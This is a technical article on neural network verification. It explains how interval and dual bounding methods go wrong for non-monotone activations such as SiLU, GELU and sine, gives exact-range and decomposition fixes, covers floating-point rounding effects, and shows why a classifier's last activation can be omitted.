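# Non-monotone activation functions in neural network verification, and when the last layer's activation can be left out

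## Background: networks, activation functions and the question verification asks

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required for every input in a given set. Testing checks only a sample of that set. If each pixel of a greyscale image may get slightly brighter or darker, the image has infinitely many variants, and classifying a thousand of them correctly does not guarantee the same for the next. A verifier covers all the variants at once, so it must account for what each operation in the network does to a whole range of values.

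A network applies an activation function, a scalar nonlinear function, to each neuron's weighted sum. This operation complicates verification. For a long time, the common activation functions never decreased as their input grew, and many verification methods came to rely on this. GELU and SiLU, which many current models use, fall before they rise. A method that assumes the activation function never decreases can therefore return a proof of a false claim about a network that uses them.

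### Networks, layer by layer

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer as a weight matrix W, a bias vector b and an activation function φ. Write h₀ = x for the input. Layer k then computes

zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ  and  hₖ = φ(zₖ),

with φ acting on each entry separately. The entries of zₖ are the pre-activations of layer k and those of hₖ its post-activations. In a network of n layers, the entries of zₙ are the logits: the outputs of the last linear layer, before any final activation.

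Papers differ on whether to apply φ to the last layer. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) leaves it out, so the network outputs logits. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) applies it, for a reason that matters only if φ can decrease. Below, y stands for the network's output scores, with or without that last activation.

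Bollig gives an example network with two inputs and three hidden neurons that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The pre-activations are x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂, and the output adds the first two post-activations and subtracts the third. Since ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) equals x₂, the output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. A second network of the same shape has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It appears to approximate the maximum, but three evaluations aren't enough to determine how large the error gets on other inputs.

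### The robustness specification

A specification is the property to prove about the outputs. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes it as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. The postcondition can concern a single score. In a well-known aircraft collision-avoidance example, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 when a slow intruder is at least 55,947 feet away from a fast aircraft. The most studied property is local robustness, which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes as the requirement that a network compute the same class for every perturbation of a given input up to a given size ε.

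To make this precise, take an input c with correct class t, and let X be the set of all x whose every entry lies within ε of the matching entry of c. Albarghouthi uses ε = 0.1 on handwritten digits, each an image of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. The margin against a competing class j is

mⱼ(x) = yₜ(x) − yⱼ(x),

and the network is robust on X if mⱼ(x) > 0 for every x in X and every j other than t. With ten digits there are nine margins to prove positive. Any x in X that makes one of them zero or negative is a counterexample.

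A proof only needs a positive number that is guaranteed to lie at or below the margin's minimum, which is why so much of the field is about bounds. Bounds are sound if they contain every value the network can take. Suppose a margin ranges over [0.3, 2.0]. The bounds [0.1, 2.6] are sound and prove the property. The bounds [−0.2, 2.6] are also sound but don't show whether the property holds, because the negative part may come from the looseness of the calculation. The bounds [0.4, 1.9] are unsound. They support a true conclusion here, but the same error on a margin that dips to −0.05 would hide a counterexample.

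Isac and colleagues call a whole algorithm sound if its answers are always correct, and complete if it terminates on every query. A complete algorithm in this sense eventually proves or refutes every property it is given. An incomplete one may answer "unknown".

### Why exact answers are hard to compute

The activation functions make verification difficult. If every φ is the identity, the network is a single affine map. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) explains that the standard verification questions then become linear programs, which are solvable in polynomial time.

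ReLU splits this into cases. Each neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero, and the network is affine only once every neuron's case is fixed. Fifty neurons that can be in either case on X give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵. Many of these are usually impossible, but no known method is fast on all networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) credits the 2017 Reluplex paper with the proof that robustness verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists, where a proposed counterexample is quick to check, and proving that none exists is the complementary problem.

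Smooth functions raise a more basic doubt about whether any algorithm can always finish with the right answer. Isac and colleagues proved that deciding verification queries for networks with sigmoid and tanh is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, the question of whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential. The problem dates from the 1950s and was still open when they wrote. Their theorem does not include SiLU, but SiLU's formula needs only arithmetic and the exponential, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also decide queries for SiLU networks. This argument does not apply directly to GELU, whose formula involves the integral of a Gaussian.

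Isac and colleagues note that computing a network's output range to within a small error is NP-complete for activations whose slope stays within fixed limits, whether they are smooth or piecewise linear. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a robust version of verification is also NP-complete, under conditions that sigmoid, tanh, GELU, Swish and the Gaussian all meet. Exact verification is harder for several functions. The same paper lists ELU, arctan and the Gaussian among those for which it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ELU and arctan are monotone but the Gaussian is not, so these complexity results do not separate monotone functions from non-monotone ones. Monotonicity matters more in practice, because it lets a verifier compute good approximate bounds with little computation.

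In practice, a complete verifier relies on branch-and-bound, which splits a problem into cases, bounds each one and splits again where the bounds do not decide. Its worst-case running time is exponential. An incomplete verifier uses a linear relaxation or some other approximation that takes polynomial time. How often complete verification times out depends on the networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gave the complete verifier α,β-CROWN 45 seconds of branch-and-bound per query on piecewise-linear networks. In the main robustness experiments, 1% of instances timed out on MNIST digits and 5% on TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing task. Those rates are modest, but the models are small. Networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*.

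### Monotone and non-monotone activation functions

Here, a function f is monotone if a ≥ b always implies f(a) ≥ f(b), and strictly increasing if a > b always implies f(a) > f(b). ReLU is monotone but not strictly increasing, since it sends both −3 and −1 to 0. Sigmoid and tanh are strictly increasing. A non-monotone function falls on some part of its domain and rises on another.

| Function | Formula | Shape | Range |
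|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | flat, then rises | [0, ∞) |
| Sigmoid σ | 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | always rises | (0, 1) |
| Tanh | (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ) | always rises | (−1, 1) |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | falls until about −0.75, then rises | from about −0.17 up |
| SiLU (Swish with β = 1) | x · σ(x) | falls until about −1.2785, then rises | from about −0.2785 up |
| Mish | x · tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)) | falls until about −1.19, then rises | from about −0.31 up |
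| Sine | sin x | rises and falls forever | [−1, 1] |
| Gaussian | exp(−x²) | rises until 0, then falls | (0, 1] |

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. Swish is the wider family x · σ(βx), where β is a constant or a trained parameter.

GELU, SiLU and Mish all dip below 0 because each multiplies x by a gate, a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. ReLU has the same form, but its gate jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. The smooth gates are positive at every negative x, so the product there is negative. As x goes to −∞, the gate shrinks faster than |x| grows, so the product approaches 0. The product is continuous and is also 0 at x = 0, so it must have a minimum in between. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) makes essentially this argument for SiLU.

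Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, give the slope of SiLU as σ(x)(1 + x(1 − σ(x))). This is zero when xσ(x) = x + 1, so SiLU's minimum value, xσ(x), is the minimum's location plus one. Meyer puts the location at −1.2785, so the value is −0.2785. GELU's minimum is shallower and closer to zero. *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) finds a value of about −0.17 at x ≈ −0.75.

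Both functions are also convex between two inflection points and concave outside them. GELU's second derivative is the standard normal density times (2 − x²), so its inflection points are at ±√2, about ±1.414. SiLU's are at about ±2.3994, according to *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020). Each function's slope reaches its minimum and maximum at these points. GELU's slope ranges from about −0.128 to 1.128, according to *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026), and SiLU's from about −0.1 to 1.1. Both functions are therefore steeper than ReLU for some positive inputs.

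"GELU" can also mean more than one function in code. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, give two fast approximations, one using tanh and the other equal to x · σ(1.702x). The second is SiLU shrunk by a factor of 1.702 along both axes, so its minimum is about −0.164, while the minimum of exact GELU is about −0.170. A lower bound of −0.165 is sound for this approximation but unsound for the exact function, so a verifier has to bound the formula the network actually runs.

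### Where these functions came from

Hendrycks and Gimpel derived GELU by averaging over a random mask that keeps an input x with probability Φ(x) and otherwise replaces it with zero. They suggested that curvature and non-monotonicity might help a network approximate complicated functions. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their GELU network had a median error of 7.89%, against 8.16% with ReLU. Elfwing and colleagues described SiLU's minimum, where the slope is zero, as a "soft floor" that discourages large weights. On a version of Tetris, their shallow SiLU networks averaged 214 points, against 191 for shallow ReLU networks, but the difference between deep networks was not significant.

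Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) found Swish through an automated search, described in *Searching for Activation Functions*. Their program assembled candidate functions from simple building blocks and trained a small network with each. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection by 0.9% for one mobile-sized network and 0.6% for a larger one. The search also found cos(x) − x and other functions with periodic parts.

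It is less clear that the dip explains Swish's accuracy. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is smooth and strictly increasing, and in the CIFAR-100 comparison by Ramachandran and colleagues it scored 76.0% on one architecture where Swish scored 75.1%. But in their overall tally, Swish beat softplus on six of the nine models and tied on two. None of these experiments separates the effect of the dip from the effect of smoothness.

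Non-monotone activation functions remain in use. BERT, the language model Google released in 2018, uses GELU, and many later language models use SiLU inside gated layers, which multiply its output by a second signal. Sine is used in networks that represent images and other signals as continuous functions, and the Gaussian is used in radial basis function networks. A verifier cannot expect to avoid the dip in a function like Swish. In a trained Swish network, Ramachandran and colleagues found a large share of pre-activations between −5 and 0, the range that contains the dip.

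Meyer wrote in 2021 that most verifiers still handled only piecewise-linear functions, and that several described as accepting general activations were implicitly restricted to monotone ones in their theory or code.

### The test neuron

A single SiLU neuron whose pre-activation z lies in [−3, 0] is enough to compare the methods. An input between 0 and 1, with weight 3 and bias −3, produces this interval.

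At z = −3 the neuron outputs −3/(1 + e³), about −0.1423. As z increases, the output falls to −0.2785 at z = −1.2785, then rises to 0 at z = 0. The true range is therefore [−0.2785, 0], and an interval computed from the endpoint values alone would miss almost half of it. The left inflection point, at z = −2.3994, also lies inside [−3, 0], so the curve is concave on the first fifth of [−3, 0] and convex on the rest.

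## Interval bounds: what monotone activations make easy and how to handle the others

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the least computationally demanding way to get sound bounds. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, one layer at a time, by doing the network's arithmetic on intervals instead of numbers. IBP can bound a layer's weighted sums whatever the activation function is, so monotonicity matters only when bounding the activation function's output.

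### How bounds pass through a layer

Suppose each post-activation hᵢ of one layer lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. A neuron in the next layer has the pre-activation z = Σ wᵢhᵢ + b. To make z as small as possible, set hᵢ to lᵢ wherever its weight is positive and to uᵢ wherever its weight is negative:

lower bound on z = Σ(wᵢ ≥ 0) wᵢlᵢ + Σ(wᵢ < 0) wᵢuᵢ + b.

Swapping l and u gives the upper bound. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses an equivalent form with midpoints and radii. If μ = (l + u)/2 and r = (u − l)/2, the new midpoints are Wμ + b and the new radii are |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. This takes two matrix multiplications instead of four, and the whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

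Let f be a monotone activation function and let z lie in [l, u]. Since f never decreases, f(l) ≤ f(z) ≤ f(u). The neuron reaches these bounds at z = l and z = u, so if f is continuous, its exact output range is [f(l), f(u)]. Computing this range takes two evaluations of f, regardless of its slope or curvature.

IBP gives sound but loose bounds for the background's example network, which returns the larger of its two inputs. Let x₁ lie in [2, 4] and x₂ in [1, 3]. The pre-activations x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂ then lie in [−1, 3], [1, 3] and [−3, −1], and ReLU turns these intervals into [0, 3], [1, 3] and [0, 0]. The output adds the first two post-activations and subtracts the third, so IBP gives [1, 6], while the true range is [2, 4]. An output of 6 would require the first two neurons to both reach 3, but the first does so only at x₂ = 1 and the second only at x₂ = 3. IBP misses this conflict because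 it bounds each neuron separately.

This loss disappears if no weight is negative. Every lower bound then comes from the input with all its entries at their lowest, and every upper bound from the input with all its entries at their highest, so running a monotone network on these two inputs gives its exact output range. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* uses this fact to write specifications for Hopfield networks, which restore corrupted patterns of signs.

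The lower bound on the correct class's score minus the upper bound on the competing class's score gives a lower bound on the margin. Merging the last linear layer into the specification before computing the bounds gives a tighter bound.

### Training networks on their interval bounds

On an ordinary trained network, IBP's bounds are often too loose to prove much. Gowal and colleagues therefore included the bounds in training. For each training image, they form worst-case logits by taking the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. The training loss combines the usual classification loss with the same loss on these worst-case logits. They start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly, because training is unstable otherwise.

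Training adjusts the networks until the simple bounds become tight. On MNIST digits with ε = 0.3, Gowal and colleagues cut the verified error rate, the share of test images not proven to be classified correctly and robustly, from an earlier 19.32% to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 photographs with ε = 8/255, it fell from 78.22% to 67.96%. They computed these rates with an exact solver instead of IBP to make the comparison fair. All their networks used ReLU.

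This approach is called certified training, and its papers usually state the monotonicity assumption. Gowal and colleagues give the endpoint rule for "increasing" functions and name ReLU, tanh and sigmoid as examples. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, define their networks with continuous, non-decreasing activations. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, assume an increasing activation "for ease of presentation", just after noting that IBP applies to general computational graphs. Outside training, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, also begin with non-decreasing activations but later lift the restriction.

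These papers are correct on this point, but someone could introduce an error by replacing ReLU with SiLU in their equations or in code that follows them.

### What endpoint evaluation gets wrong

For the test neuron, with its pre-activation in [−3, 0], endpoint evaluation gives [−0.1423, 0] instead of the true range [−0.2785, 0]. A verifier relying on the endpoints would wrongly certify that the neuron never outputs less than −0.2. The output is below −0.2 for every z between about −2.4 and −0.55, which is more than half of the interval.

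On [−3, −1], endpoint evaluation gives a lower bound of f(−3) = −0.1423 and an upper bound of f(−1) = −0.2689. This isn't a valid interval, because the lower bound is greater than the upper bound. Sorting the values gives [−0.2689, −0.1423], which still leaves out the minimum of −0.2785.

An inverted interval can also go unnoticed in later layers. Suppose the next layer adds this neuron's output to the output of another neuron, whose correct bounds are [0, 0.2]. Adding the lower bounds gives −0.1423 and adding the upper bounds gives −0.0689. This looks like an ordinary interval, but the true range of the sum is [−0.2785, 0.0577], more than four times as wide. In the midpoint form, the inverted interval has a negative radius, which cancels part of the other neuron's radius when the two are added.

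The error at either end of a single SiLU neuron's interval is always below 0.2785, the depth of the dip, but these errors add up across a layer. With 512 such neurons and outgoing weights of 0.05, a bound in the next layer could be off by as much as 7.1. Training on such bounds could increase the errors, since gradient descent might lower the loss by moving pre-activations into the dip, where the computed intervals are too narrow.

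Endpoint evaluation also breaks the more basic property that enlarging the input set never tightens the bounds. Nurlanov and colleagues rely on this property to find the largest ε at which IBP still proves robustness for each training image, and they train the network at that radius. On CIFAR-10, at an ordinary accuracy of 75%, their method raised the average certified radius from 9% to 18% of the maximum they allowed. They find each radius by locating the ε at which the IBP bound on the margin crosses zero. This works because they prove that a larger ε never improves the bound, and the proof uses non-decreasing activations.

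With SiLU and endpoint evaluation, the lower bound rises from −0.2384 to −0.1423 when the interval widens from [−2, −1] to [−3, 0]. Because the bound can improve as the interval grows, the radius at which it crosses zero may not be the largest certifiable radius, or a sound one. Exact ranges would prevent this, because a function's range over an interval always contains its range over any subinterval.

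### A hidden assumption in a verifier for "any activation function"

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) says that its verifier applies to feedforward networks with any architecture and "any activation function". Most of the method is that general. It searches for the largest violation of the specification, which is hard because the equations of all the layers must hold at once. The method therefore uses Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces those equations with weighted penalties for breaking them. Any choice of weights gives an upper bound on the worst violation, and a search for better weights lowers it.

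The relaxed problem splits into small problems. One of these, for each neuron's activation, is to maximise μz − λf(z) over z in [l, u], where μ and λ are Lagrange multipliers. This doesn't require f to be monotone. Even if f is a sigmoid, μz − λf(z) can rise and fall, so Dvijotham and colleagues find the points inside the interval where its slope is zero and compare its values there with those at the endpoints. For unusual functions, they suggest a brute-force search over a grid, which would be sound only if it also allowed for how f behaves between grid points.

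The trouble comes earlier. The relaxation needs bounds on every pre-activation and post-activation before it can start, and the paper's appendix gets them from interval arithmetic. Equations (11c) and (11d) there set the lower bound on the post-activation to f(l) and the upper bound to f(u), with no condition on f. (Anyone implementing the appendix should also know that equation (11b) has a misprint, with a lower pre-activation bound where the lower post-activation bound belongs.)

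The relaxation gives a valid upper bound because every real run of the network satisfies the relaxed problem's constraints. If an interval leaves out values that the network takes, some runs violate those constraints and the bound can be wrong. Suppose the test neuron feeds an output y = −f(z). Endpoint evaluation confines the post-activation to [−0.1423, 0] and therefore y to [0, 0.1423]. With the best dual variables, the method then reports an upper bound of at most 0.1423, although the true maximum of y is 0.2785. The appendix describes how to tighten the intervals by solving further relaxed problems, but those start from the same wrong intervals.

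Meyer cites this paper as one of two that are implicitly restricted to monotone functions. That is a fair reading of its equations, but the flaw is small and easy to fix. Replacing the two endpoint equations with exact ranges would make the intervals sound for any continuous activation, without changing the duality argument. The flaw doesn't affect the image-classification results, because those networks used smooth monotone functions such as tanh and sigmoid.

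### Exact ranges for functions that fall and rise

A continuous function on [l, u] takes its smallest and largest values either at the endpoints or at points inside where it turns. So it is enough to know where the function turns. Meyer's Proposition 3 makes this into a simple rule for functions with up to three monotone pieces. Such a function falls until it reaches its global minimum at a point p, rises until it reaches its global maximum at a point q, and falls from there on. Flat stretches are allowed. Either point may lie at infinity, which removes a piece. The exact range over [l, u] then has these ends:

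- minimum: f(p) if p lies in [l, u], and otherwise the smaller of f(l) and f(u);
- maximum: f(q) if q lies in [l, u], and otherwise the larger of f(l) and f(u).

The rule for the minimum works because, when p is outside the interval, the function takes its lowest value at an endpoint. If the interval lies to the left of p, the function only falls on it. If it lies to the right, the function may rise, fall, or rise and then fall. The argument for the maximum is the mirror image.

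SiLU has p = −1.2785 and q = +∞, so only the minimum needs special treatment. On [−3, 0] the rule gives [f(p), f(0)] = [−0.2785, 0], and on [−3, −1] it gives [−0.2785, −0.1423], both exact. On an interval to the right of p, such as [−1, 2], it agrees with endpoint evaluation. For the Gaussian exp(−x²), the maximum at 0 needs special treatment instead. On [−1, 2] endpoint evaluation gives a lower bound of 0.368 that exceeds its upper bound of 0.018, while the true range is [0.018, 1].

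According to Meyer, almost all the activation functions in the literature fit this description, including GELU, Mish and the monotone ones. The three-piece form is there mainly for their slopes, because Meyer's own verification method, mixed monotonicity, requires bounds on slopes. SiLU's slope falls, rises and falls again, turning at the function's two inflection points. Meyer applied the rule to the activation functions themselves to include IBP in a comparison on SiLU networks, because the existing implementation accepted only monotone functions.

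The extra check adds little computation time. Meyer timed IBP in Matlab on 10,000 small random networks and measured an average of 13 microseconds per neuron for SiLU, compared with 12 for ReLU, 11 for ELU and 18 for tanh. On 1,000 larger networks, SiLU and tanh both took 18 microseconds, and ReLU and ELU took 16. With exact ranges, IBP is as sound on a SiLU network as on a ReLU network. It is also loose on both, because the intervals contain no information about which neurons depend on the same input.

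Sine doesn't fit Proposition 3 because it turns infinitely often, but it is still easy to handle because every peak has the value 1 and every trough the value −1. The peaks are at π/2 + 2πk and the troughs at −π/2 + 2πk, for every integer k. The maximum over [l, u] is 1 if the interval contains a peak, and otherwise the larger of sin(l) and sin(u). The minimum is −1 if the interval contains a trough, and otherwise the smaller of the two. The interval contains a peak if there is an integer between (l − π/2)/(2π) and (u − π/2)/(2π), endpoints included. The test for a trough uses l + π/2 and u + π/2 instead. An interval of length 2π or more contains both a peak and a trough, so sine's range over it is [−1, 1].

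On [−3, 0], sine has a trough at −π/2 ≈ −1.571 and no peak, so its range is [−1, 0]. Endpoint evaluation gives [−0.1411, 0], which misses six-sevenths of the range. For SiLU, it gives almost the same interval but misses about half of the range.

For other functions with several turning points, the bounds are the smallest and largest values of f at the endpoints and at the turning points in the interval. A function with a periodic part can have no turning points. For example, cos(x) − x, which the automated search that found Swish also turned up, has the slope −sin(x) − 1, which is never positive. The function therefore never rises, and its exact range is [f(u), f(l)], the endpoint rule with the ends swapped.

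### Writing an activation as a difference of two increasing functions

Li and colleagues needed a different repair because their verifier turns verification into a search over binary variables, so that an Ising machine, a device that searches for low-energy arrangements of two-valued spins, can do part of the work. To fit an activation f such as GELU into this form, they divide the pre-activation's range into cells and bound f between two step functions. In each cell, the lower step is the smallest value of f and the upper step is the largest, so the bounds are sound for any f.

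The bounds themselves are variables in the search, and Li and colleagues compute the lower bound on a post-activation by evaluating the lower step function at the lower bound on the pre-activation. This is endpoint evaluation again, and it is the part of the method that needs monotonicity. With cells one unit wide, the lower step for the test neuron on [−3, −2] is f(−2) = −0.2384. The method would give −0.2384 as the lower bound for all of [−3, 0] and miss the minimum in the next cell. The exact-range rule doesn't fit easily here because it needs both ends of an interval and a test of what lies between them, while this formulation computes each bound from a single variable.

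So Li and colleagues rewrite the network to make every activation monotone. They use the Jordan decomposition, a classical result that expresses a function as the difference of two non-decreasing functions, f = f₊ − f₋. Starting from 0, one part accumulates the rises of f and the other its falls:

f₊(x) = f(0) + ∫₀ˣ max(f′(t), 0) dt  and  f₋(x) = ∫₀ˣ max(−f′(t), 0) dt.

This works for every locally Lipschitz function, meaning one whose steepness stays limited on any bounded interval, including SiLU, GELU and sine. The rewritten network replaces each neuron with two, which compute f₊(z) and f₋(z). The next layer's weight matrix W becomes [W, −W], so its pre-activations are Wf₊(z) − Wf₋(z) + b = Wf(z) + b, as before. Layers whose activations are already monotone need no doubling.

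For SiLU the two parts have a simple form. To the right of the minimum at p = −1.2785 the function only rises, so f₊(x) = f(x) and f₋(x) = 0. To the left it only falls, so f₊(x) stays at f(p) = −0.2785 and f₋(x) = f(p) − f(x). On [−3, 0], f₊ ranges over [−0.2785, 0] and f₋ over [−0.1362, 0]. Endpoint evaluation is correct for both, and subtracting the intervals gives

[−0.2785 − 0, 0 − (−0.1362)] = [−0.2785, 0.1362].

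The lower bound is exact, but the upper bound is too high by 0.1362. The neuron could output 0.1362 only if f₊ were evaluated at z = 0 and f₋ at z = −3. The decomposition is exact for every z, but interval arithmetic treats the two parts as if they had separate inputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that bounding the two parts separately may give looser intervals.

The table compares the three calculations for SiLU.

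| Pre-activation | Endpoint evaluation | Exact range | f₊ and f₋ bounded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, 0] | [−0.1423, 0] | [−0.2785, 0] | [−0.2785, 0.1362] |
| [−3, −1] | −0.1423 and −0.2689, inverted | [−0.2785, −0.1423] | [−0.2785, −0.1328] |
| [−5, −2] | −0.0335 and −0.2384, inverted | [−0.2384, −0.0335] | [−0.2384, −0.0335] |
| [−3, 3] | [−0.1423, 2.8577] | [−0.2785, 2.8577] | [−0.2785, 2.9939] |
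| [−1, 2] | [−0.2689, 1.7616] | [−0.2689, 1.7616] | [−0.2689, 1.7616] |

The decomposition gives exact bounds when the interval lies entirely on one side of the minimum, because one of the two parts is then constant. In general, the width of the interval it gives is the total amount by which f falls and rises over [l, u]. For the test neuron, f falls by 0.1362 and rises by 0.2785, so the decomposition gives a width of 0.4147, while the true width is 0.2785.

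For SiLU the excess is below 0.2785 for any interval, but for sine it has no upper limit. Over three full periods, sine rises and falls by a total of 12, so bounding its two parts separately gives an interval of width 12 for a function whose range has width 2. Dividing the problem into cases with narrower intervals reduces the excess. But where a method can use the exact range of each neuron, the decomposition offers no advantage, because it doubles the number of neurons and its bounds are never tighter.

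### When rounding makes a monotone function decrease

All of this treats f as a function on the real numbers. Networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, and rounding can make an increasing function decrease. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), is a substitute for sigmoid that takes less computation, and it increases everywhere on the real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a pair of inputs for which the 32-bit version of SoftSign decreases. The result is 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.0000029, which is three floating-point numbers above 15.

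Rounding in the denominator causes this. Representable numbers between 16 and 32 are twice as far apart as those between 8 and 16, so 1 + x has to be rounded, and here it rounds up. This makes the denominator slightly too large, which makes the quotient slightly too small. The true function rises by only about 10⁻⁸ between these two inputs, which is less than the rounding error.

The example comes from NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 verification problems in C. Of these, 57 concern properties of ten activation functions. Testing each property on every possible 32-bit input showed that 44 of the 57 hold. Only ten of the 57 are about monotonicity, and the rest concern linear bounds, slopes, inverses and symmetry.

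Brute force is a practical way to check that a computed function of one 32-bit number never decreases. About four billion comparisons are enough, because a function that never decreases from one representable number to the next never decreases at all.

Automated proof did much worse. The same study gave eight software verifiers, programs that prove properties of code, 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On the 57 activation properties, ESBMC gave 27 correct answers and no wrong ones, while CBMC gave 23 correct and 33 wrong. The verifiers had difficulty partly because activation functions call library routines, such as the exponential, whose code wasn't available to them. Supplying that code from a standard library eliminated almost all of CBMC's wrong answers on the problems that call such routines.

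Rounding can make bounds computed from the endpoints wrong even when f is mathematically monotone. For SoftSign on the interval from 14 to 15.0000029, the computed upper bound is 0.93749994, but the code returns 0.9375 at x = 15. The lower bound can also be wrong, because rounding f(l) to the nearest representable number may give a result above the true value.

The remedy is to widen the interval. Suppose the computed function g always stays within δ of the true monotone function f. Then for every x in [l, u],

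g(x) ≤ f(x) + δ ≤ f(u) + δ ≤ g(u) + 2δ,

and likewise g(x) ≥ g(l) − 2δ. The interval [g(l) − 2δ, g(u) + 2δ] therefore contains everything the code can return, provided that the verifier also rounds these two ends outwards. The argument needs the true function to be monotone, not the computed one.

For a single neuron these errors are tiny. The SoftSign example falls by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, while endpoint evaluation of the test neuron is wrong by 0.1362, about two million times as much. But rounding errors accumulate over many operations, and the study cites earlier work in which they were large enough to invalidate many proofs from neural network verifiers. The study also translated known counterexamples from a verification competition into C, and had to drop 2 of 208 unsafe problems because none of their counterexamples still worked. Rounding may also undermine the study's bounds for Hopfield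 networks with SoftSign, since running the lowest and highest inputs gives guaranteed bounds only if the function is still monotone when computed with rounding.

Exact ranges for non-monotone functions need similar care. SiLU's minimum value is −0.278465 to six decimal places. Storing it as −0.2785 gives a sound lower bound, but storing it as −0.2784 does not. Evaluating SiLU at a rounded location for the minimum also gives an unsound bound, because every other point on the curve is higher. The error is small because the curve is almost flat there, so using −1.2785 for the location changes the value by only about 10⁻¹⁰. Rounding the stored minimum downwards removes the problem with no practical drawback.

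## Why a classifier's last activation is usually left out

A verifier has to bound every activation function in a network's hidden layers, but it can often skip the one after the last linear layer. A classifier's answer depends only on which output is largest, so if the final function keeps the logits in the same order, the verifier can leave it out and work with the logits.

### Why the highest-scoring class stays the same

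Suppose a network applies one strictly increasing function g to all its logits, so that class i has the output yᵢ = g(zᵢ). For the correct class t and a competitor j, if zₜ > zⱼ, then g(zₜ) > g(zⱼ), because g is strictly increasing. Likewise, if zₜ < zⱼ, then g(zₜ) < g(zⱼ), and equal logits give equal outputs. The output margin yₜ − yⱼ therefore always has the same sign as the logit margin zₜ − zⱼ.

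Each output margin has the same sign as the corresponding logit margin at every input, so the output margins are all positive on the input set X exactly when the logit margins are. A proof of robustness for the logits is therefore also a proof for the outputs, and any counterexample for one is a counterexample for the other. The margins can differ in size, though. Logits of 4 and 2 have a margin of 2, while their sigmoid outputs, 0.982 and 0.881, have a margin of about 0.1.

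Papers often omit the last activation because, according to Meyer, a monotone one "would only change the output values but not their relative comparison". This holds exactly only if the function is strictly increasing, as the example of a final ReLU below shows. Meyer's own definition keeps the last activation because the definition allows non-monotone functions, which can reverse the order of the outputs.

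Most classifiers end in softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

sᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / S,  where S = Σₖ exp(zₖ).

The proof above doesn't cover softmax, because each output depends on all the logits. Logits of (3, 3) give the first class a probability of 0.5, while (2, 0) give it 0.88, although its own logit is lower. But at any single input all the outputs share the denominator S, so

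sₜ − sⱼ = (exp(zₜ) − exp(zⱼ)) / S.

Since S is positive and the exponential is strictly increasing, this difference has the same sign as zₜ − zⱼ. Softmax can therefore be left out too.

*Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues, 2020) studies the whole family of functions that keep every strict inequality and every tie among the logits. The paper uses them to calibrate a trained classifier, which means adjusting its confidence scores to match how often it is right, without changing its predictions. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number is one such adjustment. Because these functions keep the order of the logits at every input, a robustness proof for the original logits remains valid after the adjustment.

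Many papers define a network without an activation after the last layer. Examples are *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023). The digit classifier in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) uses its softmax layer only during training, and the verification problem compares logits.

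### Folding the last linear layer into the margin

Without a final activation, the logits are linear in h, the post-activations of the last hidden layer. Let wₜ and wⱼ be the rows of the last weight matrix for the two classes, with biases bₜ and bⱼ. Then

zₜ − zⱼ = (wₜ − wⱼ) · h + (bₜ − bⱼ).

A verifier can use this single linear function in place of the last layer and bound the margin directly. Gowal and colleagues call this step "elision of the last layer". Zhang and colleagues bound the two logits separately in the main text of their CROWN paper, but mention the step in a footnote as an improvement to the algorithm. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes it as making the last linear layer the objective function, and notes that other algorithms do the same.

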